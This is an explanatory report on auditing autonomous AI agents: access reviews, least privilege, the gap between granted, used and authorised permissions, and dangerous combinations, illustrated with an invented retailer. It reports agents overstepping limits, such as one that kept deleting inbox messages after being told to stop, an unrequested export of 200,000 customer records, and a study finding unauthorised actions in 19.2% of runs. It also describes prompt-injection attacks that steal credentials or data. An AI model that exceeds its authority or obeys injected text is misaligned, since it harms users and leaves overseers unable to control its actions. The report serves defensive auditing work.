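# Auditing autonomous AI agents: permissions, logs and the worst they could do unsupervised

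## AI agents and the periodic access review

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and takes a series of actions using software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, change code and investigate security alarms, often without anyone approving each step. These companies need to check periodically what their agents can do and how much harm they could cause before anyone stopped them. For employees and ordinary programs, auditors have long covered part of this with the access review, a scheduled check of whether each account on a computer system still needs the permissions it holds. Access reviews only partly work for agents, because they rely on assumptions about people and programs that don't hold for agents.

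### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot look up an order or move money. A developer turns the model into an agent by adding written instructions that describe the job, tools (other programs the model can call), credentials (passwords or digital keys that prove to those programs who is making a request), and a controlling program that passes text between the model and the tools.

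In an invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the work runs roughly as follows.

1. The controlling program gives the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is one request to a program in a fixed format. Here the call asks for the customer's order.
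3. The controlling program sends the call to the customer database with the agent's credentials. The database checks what those credentials allow and returns either the record or a refusal.
4. The controlling program adds the result to the text in front of the model, and the model produces its next call, perhaps a refund for the price of the lamp.
5. The loop repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a call, or until the controlling program reaches a limit on time or steps.

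Nobody at the retailer specified the sequence "look up, refund, reply". If the database had returned no order, the model might have searched by surname or written back to ask for a receipt. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) contrasts a chatbot, which drafts an email, with an agent, which acts on its own decisions by calling other systems and changing their settings.

The third step matters most to an auditor. The instructions might tell the agent to refund only customers with a genuine claim, and a good model will mostly comply, but the payment system checks only the credentials and the amount. The agent's authority is what the retailer has asked or allowed it to do, and this can be much narrower than what the systems will let it do.

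### Accounts, permissions and logs

An account is the identity under which a computer system recognises a person or a program. A service account is one that belongs to a program. A permission is an action on a resource that the system will let the account perform. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes, for example, permission to read from permission to write. It calls the holder of permissions a "principal" and describes the principal as the unit of accountability, since a system can trace an action only as far as the account that performed it.

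The trace is the log, a chronological record of which account did what, to which resource, and with what result. An agent log also includes the agent's inputs, its tool calls, the results of those calls and, where the organisation keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

Logs are more useful when each account has only one user. *Personnel / User Issues*, a chapter of the 1995 computer security handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advised organisations to tie each account to a named employee rather than a role such as "accountant", because shared accounts make it harder to trace what one person did. AI agents have revived this problem. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, David Goldschlag, who heads the security vendor Aembit, says that agents inherit the permissions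 of human staff and work under shared accounts. If an agent issues a refund through an employee's account, the ordinary system log shows that the employee issued it.

### Least privilege and the access review

Reviewers judge permissions by least privilege, the principle that an account should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), the usual citation, wanted programs and users to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017) was still showing that page to computer security students four decades later, in *Principles*. Saltzer (1973) had already credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal memo about a multi-user operating system.

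Both texts give auditing as a reason for least privilege. The memo argues that a designer should make connections between programs impossible unless a task needs them, because whoever certifies the system then has fewer possible defects to look for. The 1975 paper adds that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege. So even an unused permission adds to what could go wrong and to what a reviewer has to rule out.

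By 1995 offices had a routine for applying least privilege. As NIST described it, a supervisor requests an account for an employee, the application's manager approves it, and systems staff create it with the requested level of access, often by copying a ready-made profile for that job. Somebody then reviews the accounts from time to time, checking whether each is still active, whether its access fits least privilege and whether management's approval is up to date. NIST considered it good practice for each application's manager to review every user's access monthly and sign a list.

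That manager had to sign because, although systems staff can confirm that an account has the access somebody asked for, often only the manager knows whether the job still requires it. Outside auditors might go further and ask, for instance, how many employees should be able to print cheques at all. The reviews were meant to catch, among other problems, what NIST called "authorization creep", in which an employee moves to a new post and receives its permissions but keeps the old ones.

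The current American catalogue of safeguards, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, keeps this structure. It tells organisations to assign account managers, specify each account's privileges, monitor how accounts are used, and review them at a frequency the organisation sets. It lists service accounts as a type of account, so an ordinary review already covers an agent that has one. Another control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, has reviewers check whether each privilege is still needed and remove or reassign it if not.

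Many people violate the principle of least privilege, though few oppose it. By 1973 Saltzer had found no case where it seriously conflicted with a system's purpose, and he attributed most violations to short-term programming convenience. In 1995 NIST noted that when access requests take a long time, people ask for more than they need to avoid waiting again. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio gave Zorz much the same account of agents in 2026. He said it is hard to decide in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to break the workflow that made it useful, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

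### What an agent changes

In an access review, a reviewer checks whether an account needs its permissions. This is mostly sufficient for an ordinary program, because the program's code determines how it will use them. A payroll program that can write to the salary table performs a few known operations on it, and the reviewer can read the code to see which ones. An agent's code contains little more than a loop that calls a model. The model chooses the actions at run time, and its choices depend on the text it has just read, some of which may come from strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

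Employees also choose how to use their permissions, and NIST acknowledged in 1995 that the greater harm comes from staff who misuse access they legitimately hold, which access controls cannot prevent. It relied partly on deterrence, since staff who expect auditors to discover misconduct are less likely to try it. Nobody can count on the prospect of dismissal to deter an agent. Because an agent has something like an employee's latitude without the employee's reasons for caution, organizations have to rely more on restricting its permissions.

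Agents also act faster than people. An agent that issues sixty refunds a minute would add 3,600 to the log in an hour, and a reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each would need thirty hours to read them. Netskope (2026), which sells security software, reported that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has done it. A monthly sign-off is frequent enough for misuse at a clerk's pace, but it comes late for an agent that can do a month of a clerk's work in a morning.

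Agents also accumulate permissions they no longer need, a problem known as authorization creep, and this is harder to notice than with staff. When an employee changes jobs, the personnel office knows the date, and the transfer prompts someone to remove the old access. An agent's work can change without any formal transfer. Somebody finds that it handles refunds well and connects it to the delivery system, and later somebody else connects it to the stock list. Each addition is sensible by itself, but if the agent stops handling refunds, it keeps the permissions for that task unless someone remembers to remove them.

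The last change, replacing the model, has no good precedent in the older practice. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a newer version, or the retailer may switch to a cheaper one. The same email may then lead to different tool calls, even though the account, tools, credentials and permissions are unchanged. The catalogue's reason for repeating reviews is that the need for a privilege can change as an organisation's work, its technology or the threats against it change. After a model upgrade, the need may be the same even though a different model is using the privilege. A reviewer who compares this quarter's permissions with last quarter's will find no difference.

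### How many organisations let agents act alone

Zorz reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The wording matters a great deal here, because 84% said they had visibility when the survey asked more loosely about how AI systems reach data and other systems.

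The survey has a commercial sponsor, Illumio, which employs Nandakumara. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) names the company as the publisher, and its own *Lateral Movement in Cyberattacks Continues to Evade Detection, Exposing Critical Visibility Gaps* (2025) calls it "the breach containment company". Illumio gains when customers decide to restrict what AI can reach. Its survey supports that decision, with 69% of respondents rating limiting access above predicting threats. The 70% figure counts organisations that have dropped approval for some actions, but an organisation in that group may still require a person to approve most of what its agents do.

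Other surveys found similar results, though none is disinterested and all rely on what respondents believe about their own organisations. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells credentials in AI auditing, polled more than 3,400 people working in audit, security and related fields. Of these, 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. More than half said their AI can act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval.

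SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% of organisations cannot easily produce a full record of one agent's last thirty days. That figure comes from a much smaller survey, of 202 technology leaders, publicised by Cequence, another security vendor. It is close to the 51% in Illumio's survey who could not audit every action. "About half" seems a fair reading of the two together, since neither figure is likely to be accurate to the percentage point.

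### The refund agent and the maintenance agent

The fictional retailer runs two agents. The refund agent handles customers' refund requests. The maintenance agent looks after the production database, which holds the live data the shop runs on, and takes its jobs from a task queue, a shared list that other programs add requests to. The table lists what the retailer's systems let each agent do.

| Agent | Permission | Why the retailer granted it |
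|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Read the support mailbox, to which anyone can write | Customers send their requests there |
| Refund agent | Read 200,000 customer records | To match a request to an order |
| Refund agent | Send email | To reply to customers |
| Refund agent | Issue refunds of up to $200 each, at up to 60 a minute, without sign-off | To settle small claims at once |
| Refund agent | Write to the task queue | To report faulty records |
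| Maintenance agent | Read the task queue | To receive its jobs |
| Maintenance agent | Read and change the production database | To correct and tidy the data |

This setup is ordinary. The retailer limited the size of refunds and how quickly the agent can issue them, but did not require human approval because customers with a broken lamp don't like to wait. A manager checking the table row by row, as in 1995, would probably sign every row and record both accounts as in order, since each permission serves a task that one of the agents performs.

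## Permissions: what an agent was granted, what it uses and what it was authorised to do

The manager who signs every row of the retailer's table confirms only that each permission suits a job the agent does. To find out what the agent has done with those permissions, and whether anybody wanted it done, a reviewer has to compare three sets of actions that an ordinary access review tends not to separate: those the agent's permissions allow, those it has taken and those it was authorised to take.

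The granted set contains every action the retailer's systems would let the agent perform. The used set contains the actions it performed in some period, such as the last 90 days. The authorised set contains the actions it had the authority to perform. The retailer can get the granted set from its systems' settings and the used set from its logs, but no system stores the authorised set. A reviewer has to piece it together from the agent's written instructions, company policy and the requests people make.

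Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts an incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm with her before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. Under her instruction, the agent was not authorised to delete messages without confirmation, but it still had permission to do so in her mail account.

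Each gap between the sets calls for a different response. Permissions that the agent holds but has not used may be worth removing. If the agent did something without authority, the reviewer has an incident to investigate, even if it caused no loss. The agent's permissions usually also allow many actions that it has no authority to take and has not yet taken. Only the model's own choices prevent these actions, so the permissions that allow them are the ones a reviewer should most want to restrict. Permissions can also be too narrow. If the retailer asks for something they don't cover, the job fails, and somebody in a hurry may fix it by granting far more access than the job needs.

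The comparison works only if the reviewer describes all three sets in the same detail. "Can use the customer database" is too vague to compare with "may look up the customer who wrote in". *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a permission by four things: the tool, the operation, the resource and the scope. The refund agent, for example, might have permission to use the customer database (tool) to read (operation) the order history (resource) of all customers (scope). Its authority differs only in scope, which is limited to the customer who wrote in.

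### Taking the inventory

The inventory starts with the agents, and a list of approved projects will probably miss some. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents, warns other security chiefs that an employee has already connected an agent to something without telling them. Clinton adds that refusing requests leads to more agents nobody can monitor. A reviewer should therefore also search service accounts, outside applications that staff have given access to their mail and files, and bills from model suppliers. Each agent needs a named owner who can explain its purpose. The owner may work outside IT. At Anthropic, non-engineers built the agents that the compliance teams run.

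The identity an agent acts under determines where the reviewer has to look for its permissions. An agent with its own service account has only that account's permissions, and its actions appear in the logs under its own name. An agent that works through an employee's login can do whatever the employee can do, and Clinton holds the person at the keyboard accountable for the result. Delegated access falls between the two. An employee lets an agent act for them in other systems while they do something else, often by approving it on an "allow this app" screen that uses OAuth, a standard that gives a program a limited key instead of a password. Clinton considers accountability ambiguous here, because the agent acts under a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. The inventory should record both the agent's name and the employee's.

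A valid credential also doesn't show who authorised an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority from the human user through the organisation running the agent, the agent and any sub-agents to the tool. Suppose a warehouse clerk who isn't allowed to see customers' addresses asks the refund agent for one. The agent's permissions cover the lookup, but the clerk had no authority to request it. Security specialists call an intermediary misused like this a confused deputy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of the frameworks developers use to build agents, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised, so they do little to prevent this misuse.

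The reviewer lists the separate operations within each tool. A connection to an email system may let an agent read, draft, send and delete messages, and these operations carry very different risks. The available permissions are often broader than the job requires. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined connected applications including a Google Drive add-on for the messaging service Slack, which needs to create files and change who can see them but asks for permission to see, edit, create and delete everything in the user's Drive. Clinton recommends removing individual operations, so that an agent can draft messages without sending them, or search records without deleting them. This works less well if the agent also has a web browser or a command line because, as Clinton points out, it could use an engineer's browser to delete a live resource.

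Permissions can also limit arguments, the details that the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as a recipient or an amount. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a landlord's notice and changes a standing rent payment to the new amount. The notice also contains an attacker's hidden instruction to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. The legitimate change and the theft use the same tool and differ only in their arguments, so a rule that lists permitted tools has to allow both or neither.

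Sharma and colleagues also tested various sets of rules against a large number of unnecessary tool calls, weighting each call by the harm it could do. A rule that listed only the tools each task needed let through 35.5% of the weighted total, while one that also fixed the arguments let through 0.2%. They wrote the stricter rule from the known correct answers, so a company could not expect to match it, but the difference shows why a list of connected systems is too coarse for a review. Such a list is even less specific than a list of tools, because one system can contain many tools.

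The reviewer checks data scope next. The refund agent needs one customer's record at a time but can read 200,000. A line in a settings file may contain a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every operation or every resource of some type, so the reviewer has to expand wildcards before counting permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) did this for 789 ordinary cloud applications. Developers had granted an average of roughly 680 permissions per application, while the applications required an average of 2.4. Wildcards inflate the average granted, and the medians were 9 granted and 1 required. These applications were not agents, but developers who write permissions for agents have much the same tools and deadlines.

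The reviewer also records any stored credentials that the agent could read. Someone who takes over the agent could copy a key and use it elsewhere after the retailer has switched the agent off. Clinton's rule is that an agent's environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. Anthropic has a separate program add the real credentials to each request after it leaves that environment. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that a separate service issues for each operation, which also limits the harm if one leaks into a log.

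Finally, an agent may start sub-agents to do part of its task. Surapani and colleagues warn that these can have their own memories and credentials. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system in which an agent delegates work and proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get in the same step, while the surrounding software sets a limit on authority for the whole task. Without such a limit, the reviewer should assume that a sub-agent can receive all of its parent's authority.

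### Ninety days of the refund agent

The retailer's table has five lines for the refund agent. A reviewer opens each tool's settings and finds that those five lines contain twelve permissions. The reviewer compares the permissions with the logs from 1 July to 28 September, then asks the agent's owner about each one.

| Tool | Operation | Used in 90 days | What the reviewer learns from the owner |
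|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Read new messages | Yes | Authorised |
| Support mailbox | Open attachments | Yes | Authorised, for photographs of damage |
| Support mailbox | Read archived messages | No | Left over from a trial |
| Customer database | Look up one customer | Yes | Authorised |
| Customer database | Search by surname | No | Customers must now give an order number |
| Customer database | Export records in bulk | Once | Nobody asked for it or allowed it |
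| Email | Send a message | Yes | Authorised |
| Payment system | Refund up to $200 | Yes | Authorised for genuine claims |
| Payment system | Refund as store credit | No | The shop no longer offers store credit |
| Payment system | List a whole year's refunds | No | The accounts team needs it at year end |
| Task queue | Add a task | Yes | Authorised, for faulty records |
| Task queue | Read a task's status | No | The database team now replies by email |

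The agent used seven of its twelve permissions. The retailer can remove four of the five unused ones. The accounts team needs the fifth, which lets the agent list a year's refunds, when it closes the books, but a review that ends in September would not show this. A 90-day window covers about a quarter of the year, so it will miss an annual task roughly three times in four. If a need arises at random twice a year on average, the chance of seeing no use in 90 days is e^(−2 × 90/365), or about 61%. The retailer might do best to remove the year-end permission now and grant it again each December, but someone has to know about the year-end task to do this. Software can compile the list of unused permissions from activity logs, but *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, from Amazon's cloud business, leaves the judgement about upcoming work to human reviewers.

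The bulk export is the opposite case. In August several customers complained about the same faulty lamp, and the agent exported all 200,000 customer records to find other buyers. It could have looked up the complainants one at a time. The file stayed in temporary storage, and nobody outside the retailer received it. The database recorded a successful operation by an account with permission to perform it. If the retailer removed only unused permissions, the agent would lose the one for the year-end list but could still export every customer record.

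Even the rows marked as authorised need checking, because the owner authorised refunds only for genuine claims and the payment log does not show whether a claim was genuine. The reviewer has to compare individual refunds with the emails that led to them.

An agent may also use a permission it doesn't need. If it chooses a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, the log makes the powerful permission look necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) calls this over-privileged tool selection, a term that includes switching to a more powerful tool after a weaker one fails for a temporary reason unrelated to permissions. This seems to be common, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did it more than 30% of the time. For each permission used, the reviewer should therefore also ask whether a narrower one would have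 been enough.

A new model can change which permissions an agent uses. In November 2025 Anthropic moved an agent that helps with security incidents to a newer Claude model. Clinton reports that the agent's tools, permissions and instructions stayed the same. During an incident, the agent found the cause and asked another agent to write a fix before any human was present, which it had never done before. A person still reviewed the code before it went live. Ninety days of logs from one model are weak evidence of what its successor will use, so a reviewer should separate logs from before and after a model change.

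### How often agents exceed their authority

In the invented example, the retailer found one unauthorised operation among seven. The best source for a measured rate is *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In that study, agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

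The researchers began with 44 documented cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, taken from news reports, online forums, research and other public sources. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions the user had not authorised. They then expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks across ten areas of work and private life by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent. A reviewer could use the same kind of contract to record what an agent is authorised to do, which companies rarely write down in a form anyone can check.

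Each task ran in a simulated environment designed to leave the unauthorised action possible. The agent could always finish the task without taking that action, and could consult a simulated user, who replied only when asked. Zhang and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort and inside three controlling programs, known as harnesses, and every task ran once in each of the 24 combinations. Another model then judged whether any of the listed actions had occurred. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.

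Agents took unauthorised actions in every combination tested. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. The harness affected the rate for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Completing the task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authorisation, since 19.1% of completed runs contained an unauthorised action. In one failed run, the user had asked for a target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file there.

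The most important finding for reviews may be that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.6% of runs when somebody had planted a malicious instruction, and in 23.5% when the pressure was innocent. Innocent pressures included a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applied, and a proper procedure that took more steps than an available shortcut. The refund agent's bulk export was a shortcut of this kind, and a reviewer who looked only for signs of attack would miss it. A reviewer who looked only for damage would also miss many oversteps, because agents overstepped about as often when the action did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

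Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't establish that asking prevents overstepping, because the runs in which an agent asks may differ in other ways. Unlike most employees, the simulated user also always answered and never changed its mind.

The design of Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't support applying the 19.2% to a company's everyday work, although they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. They built every task around a known way of overstepping and put pressure on the agent in each, and ordinary work should contain fewer such moments. But they counted only the actions listed in each contract, so an agent could overstep in some other way and still pass. Runs lasted about five minutes at most, which leaves out anything that develops over days.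 The rate for a deployed agent could therefore be higher or lower. The study does show that current models often use permissions that go beyond their authority.

It can be unclear what an agent was authorised to do. In one of the three cases where the human and the judging model disagreed, a user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human judged that this went too far, while the model classed it as reasonable context. Reviewers will face the same difficulty, and a sentence from the owner in advance about what the agent may do would settle more of these cases than arguing about them afterwards.

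### Narrowing permissions task by task

Much of the excess in an agent's permissions comes from granting it, all at once, everything that any of its tasks might need. Several research groups have tried to define a smaller set for each task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026), an independent researcher, compared this approach with limits by department, which is roughly what a conventional access review enforces. The test used invented office tasks and 15 possible permissions, each weighted by risk. Departmental limits removed 27.9% of the total risk weight. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%.

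That second figure makes the method look better than it is, because it also counts permissions the task needed. At the recommended setting, the small model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks. Noyan had set a limit of 10% in advance for practical use, and no setting of the small model met it. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld needed permissions less often (in 11% of tasks at its standard setting) but granted more unnecessary ones.

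Permissions can also change during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles this with written rules about tools and their arguments. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the rules at first allow only a search for that email. When the list turns out to include posting a summary on Slack, a language model proposes rules that also allow reading recent mail and posting there. A separate program then uses formal logic to check whether the proposed rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval, but a change that only restricts the agent further takes effect at once.

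In the researchers' tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the share of prompt injections that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had the system automatically approve every expansion of permissions.

Sharma and colleagues ran the same tests on Progent and four other systems, using AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Of the other four, CaMeL and AC4A enforce a program or policy that a model writes for the task, while Permission Assistant and the Auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have a model judge each call. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model making those decisions. The second column shows the share of unnecessary calls that each system allowed, weighted by harm.

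| System | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 8.8% | 85.6% and 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 41.5% | 86.6% and 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 22.7% | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 30.9% | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5%, on a smaller set of calls | 92.4% and 89.0% |

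The first four systems are too close in the second column to rank, since AC4A's score varied between 9.6% and 13.6% when the researchers repeated the test with identical inputs. The systems differ far more in how many tasks they cause to fail. Progent and AC4A allowed about the same amount of unnecessary access, yet Progent lost no tasks overall and AC4A lost more than a third of those the agent could otherwise complete. A wrongly refused call can add just one step or make the whole task impossible. A company choosing such a system would need to test it on its own tasks, because neither the access it removes nor the calls it refuses predict how much work will fail.

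There is less evidence about delay. Noyan did not time the two models side by side, but cites published figures of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to begin answering, and tens to hundreds of milliseconds for small models like the one in the study. A one-second delay per task hardly matters to a customer waiting for a refund, but the same delay on every call might if the task needs forty calls.

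Waiting for a person takes much longer, and the person may approve too much. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Standing rules reduced approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked about every action, and they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing rules. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as the rule, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

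An agent's exposure depends on how long it holds permissions as well as how many it holds. Yu and colleagues count one unit of exposure for each unneeded permission at each step of a task. For example, a three-step task might require permission to read a file, then to change a setting, then to send a message. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, two are unneeded at every step, for a total of six. If it receives each one when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero. Reaching zero requires knowing in advance exactly what every step needs, which was possible in Yu and colleagues' simulation but would not be in a real company. Still, letting permissions expire after use reduces exposure separately from narrowing the initial grant, and an inventory that lists only an agent's current permissions will not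 show which ones should have lapsed.

A task often has no single smallest set of sufficient permissions, although all these methods assume one exists. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and found no single smallest choice for about 30% of the tasks constructed for Microsoft's services and 3.2% of those for Google's. To read the basic details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can hold either a permission that covers 286 operations, including changes to data, or a read-only one that covers 565. Neither contains the other. Official risk ratings may not help. Microsoft gives the same rating to two permissions that would each suffice for the same task, though one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other 11. For such tasks,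 the inventory should state which risk the owner chose to accept and why.

An easier approach is to get the model to use less privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labelling each tool with its privilege level cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce them. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use less authority and reduced excess authority by 7 points. Both papers present these methods as additions to enforced limits, which is surely right, because the model still has the permissions it does not use.

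Narrowing the refund agent's permissions by task could mean that each incoming email gives the agent access to one customer's record and lets it issue one refund, up to the price of the order. The bulk export in August would then have failed. Some honest claims would also fail, such as when a customer writes from a new address or has their daughter write for them, and the retailer would need staff to handle those.

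## Reach: what separate permissions allow in combination

An agent's reach is everything it can bring about by combining its permissions, including through other agents and systems. The inventory lists each of the refund agent's twelve permissions in its own row, which the owner can approve or strike out. But twelve permissions make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and nobody has reviewed those combinations. The refund agent's permission to add tasks to the queue seems harmless, and so does the maintenance agent's permission to read the queue. Together they give any stranger who can send an email a possible route to the production database.

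*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three tools. The first reads a secret key into memory shared with the other tools, the second writes that memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to an outside debugging service. Each tool is harmless by itself, but an agent that calls all three sends the key to a service that never needed it. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering". In its example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company, passing every permission check.

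*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines the general case as a series of calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, each of which the agent is authorised to make, but whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. A system that checks one call at a time will not detect this, because no single call breaks a rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore advises companies to review each capability "alone and in combination".

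Such combinations are common in real agents. Santra and colleagues built a program that traces how data can move between an agent's tools, and ran it on 43 agents from public code repositories, which had about six tools each. It found 123 paths that would let an attacker run code or obtain credentials, and the researchers confirmed all 123 by hand. It also found about 1,800 less severe paths, mostly openings for prompt injection, but only another AI model checked those. The researchers built working attacks for ten of the paths. Two of these attacks ran code as the agent started up, before its model had decided anything, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented them.

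### Dangerous combinations

The best-known dangerous combination of permissions lets an outsider steal data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against any agent that can read material written by strangers, read private data and send information out. A stranger can use prompt injection, placing instructions in that material to make the agent send out the private data. Even loading an image can leak data, because the agent can put stolen text in the image's web address.

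Willison lists 17 products in which this weakness had appeared by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The suppliers fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they cannot do this for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers. A single tool can also create this weakness. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code.

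A real theft at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, seems to have followed this pattern. According to AgentWiki, a secondary source, somebody hid instructions in the title of a bug report, which an AI agent read while sorting reports. The attacker obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version, so the agent's reach included the computers of anyone who installed that version.

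The refund agent has all three of Willison's ingredients, since it reads a public mailbox, can look up 200,000 customers and sends email. It can also pay out money, which a thief might prefer to customer data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers payments by widening "private data" to include sensitive systems and "sending information out" to include changing anything. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place.

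The retailer can't easily give up any of them. Customers are strangers, and the agent needs their records to match a claim to an order. The retailer could restrict the agent's email to the address on the order, which would make data theft much harder, but the agent would still issue refunds and so would still need supervision under Meta's rule. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. August's bulk export of customer records, for example, involved no attacker.

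An agent can also approve access that it doesn't have itself, which Parisel (2026) calls gatekeeping in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. Neither of the retailer's agents does this, but suppose the refund agent could approve other agents' requests to open payroll files. An access review would correctly show that the refund agent cannot read payroll, but might overlook that it decides who can. The danger grows if whoever wants the access can influence the decision. In one of Parisel's examples, two agents each have narrow permissions. The first writes evidence to a review queue, and the second reads it and decides whether to release something to the first.

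The retailer does have the third dangerous combination, in which one agent writes something that another reads and acts on. Suppose a customer's email claims that a group of records is faulty and should be deleted. The refund agent adds a task to the queue, and the maintenance agent, which can change the production database, deletes the records. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) classifies passing instructions between agents this way as a confused-deputy attack. In one of Santra and colleagues' demonstrations, text planted in material that one agent read spread to every agent in the system, and the attacker's contact details appeared in the final answer.

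Agents can also extend their reach through other agents without an attacker being involved. Anthropic's incident-response agent, for example, asked a second agent to write a fix. Sub-agents extend reach too. Willison reports that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in which hidden text on a web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and send them out through a sub-agent that controlled a browser.

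A chart of who delegated work to whom would not show the link through the retailer's queue, because the refund agent has no authority over the maintenance agent. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a separate graph of where content comes from and where it can go. They also say that one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation is how to limit what an agent can accumulate across many permitted calls.

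### Whether an account can ever acquire a permission

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure a reviewer might use can determine, for every system, whether a given account could ever acquire a given permission. In technical terms, the question is undecidable.

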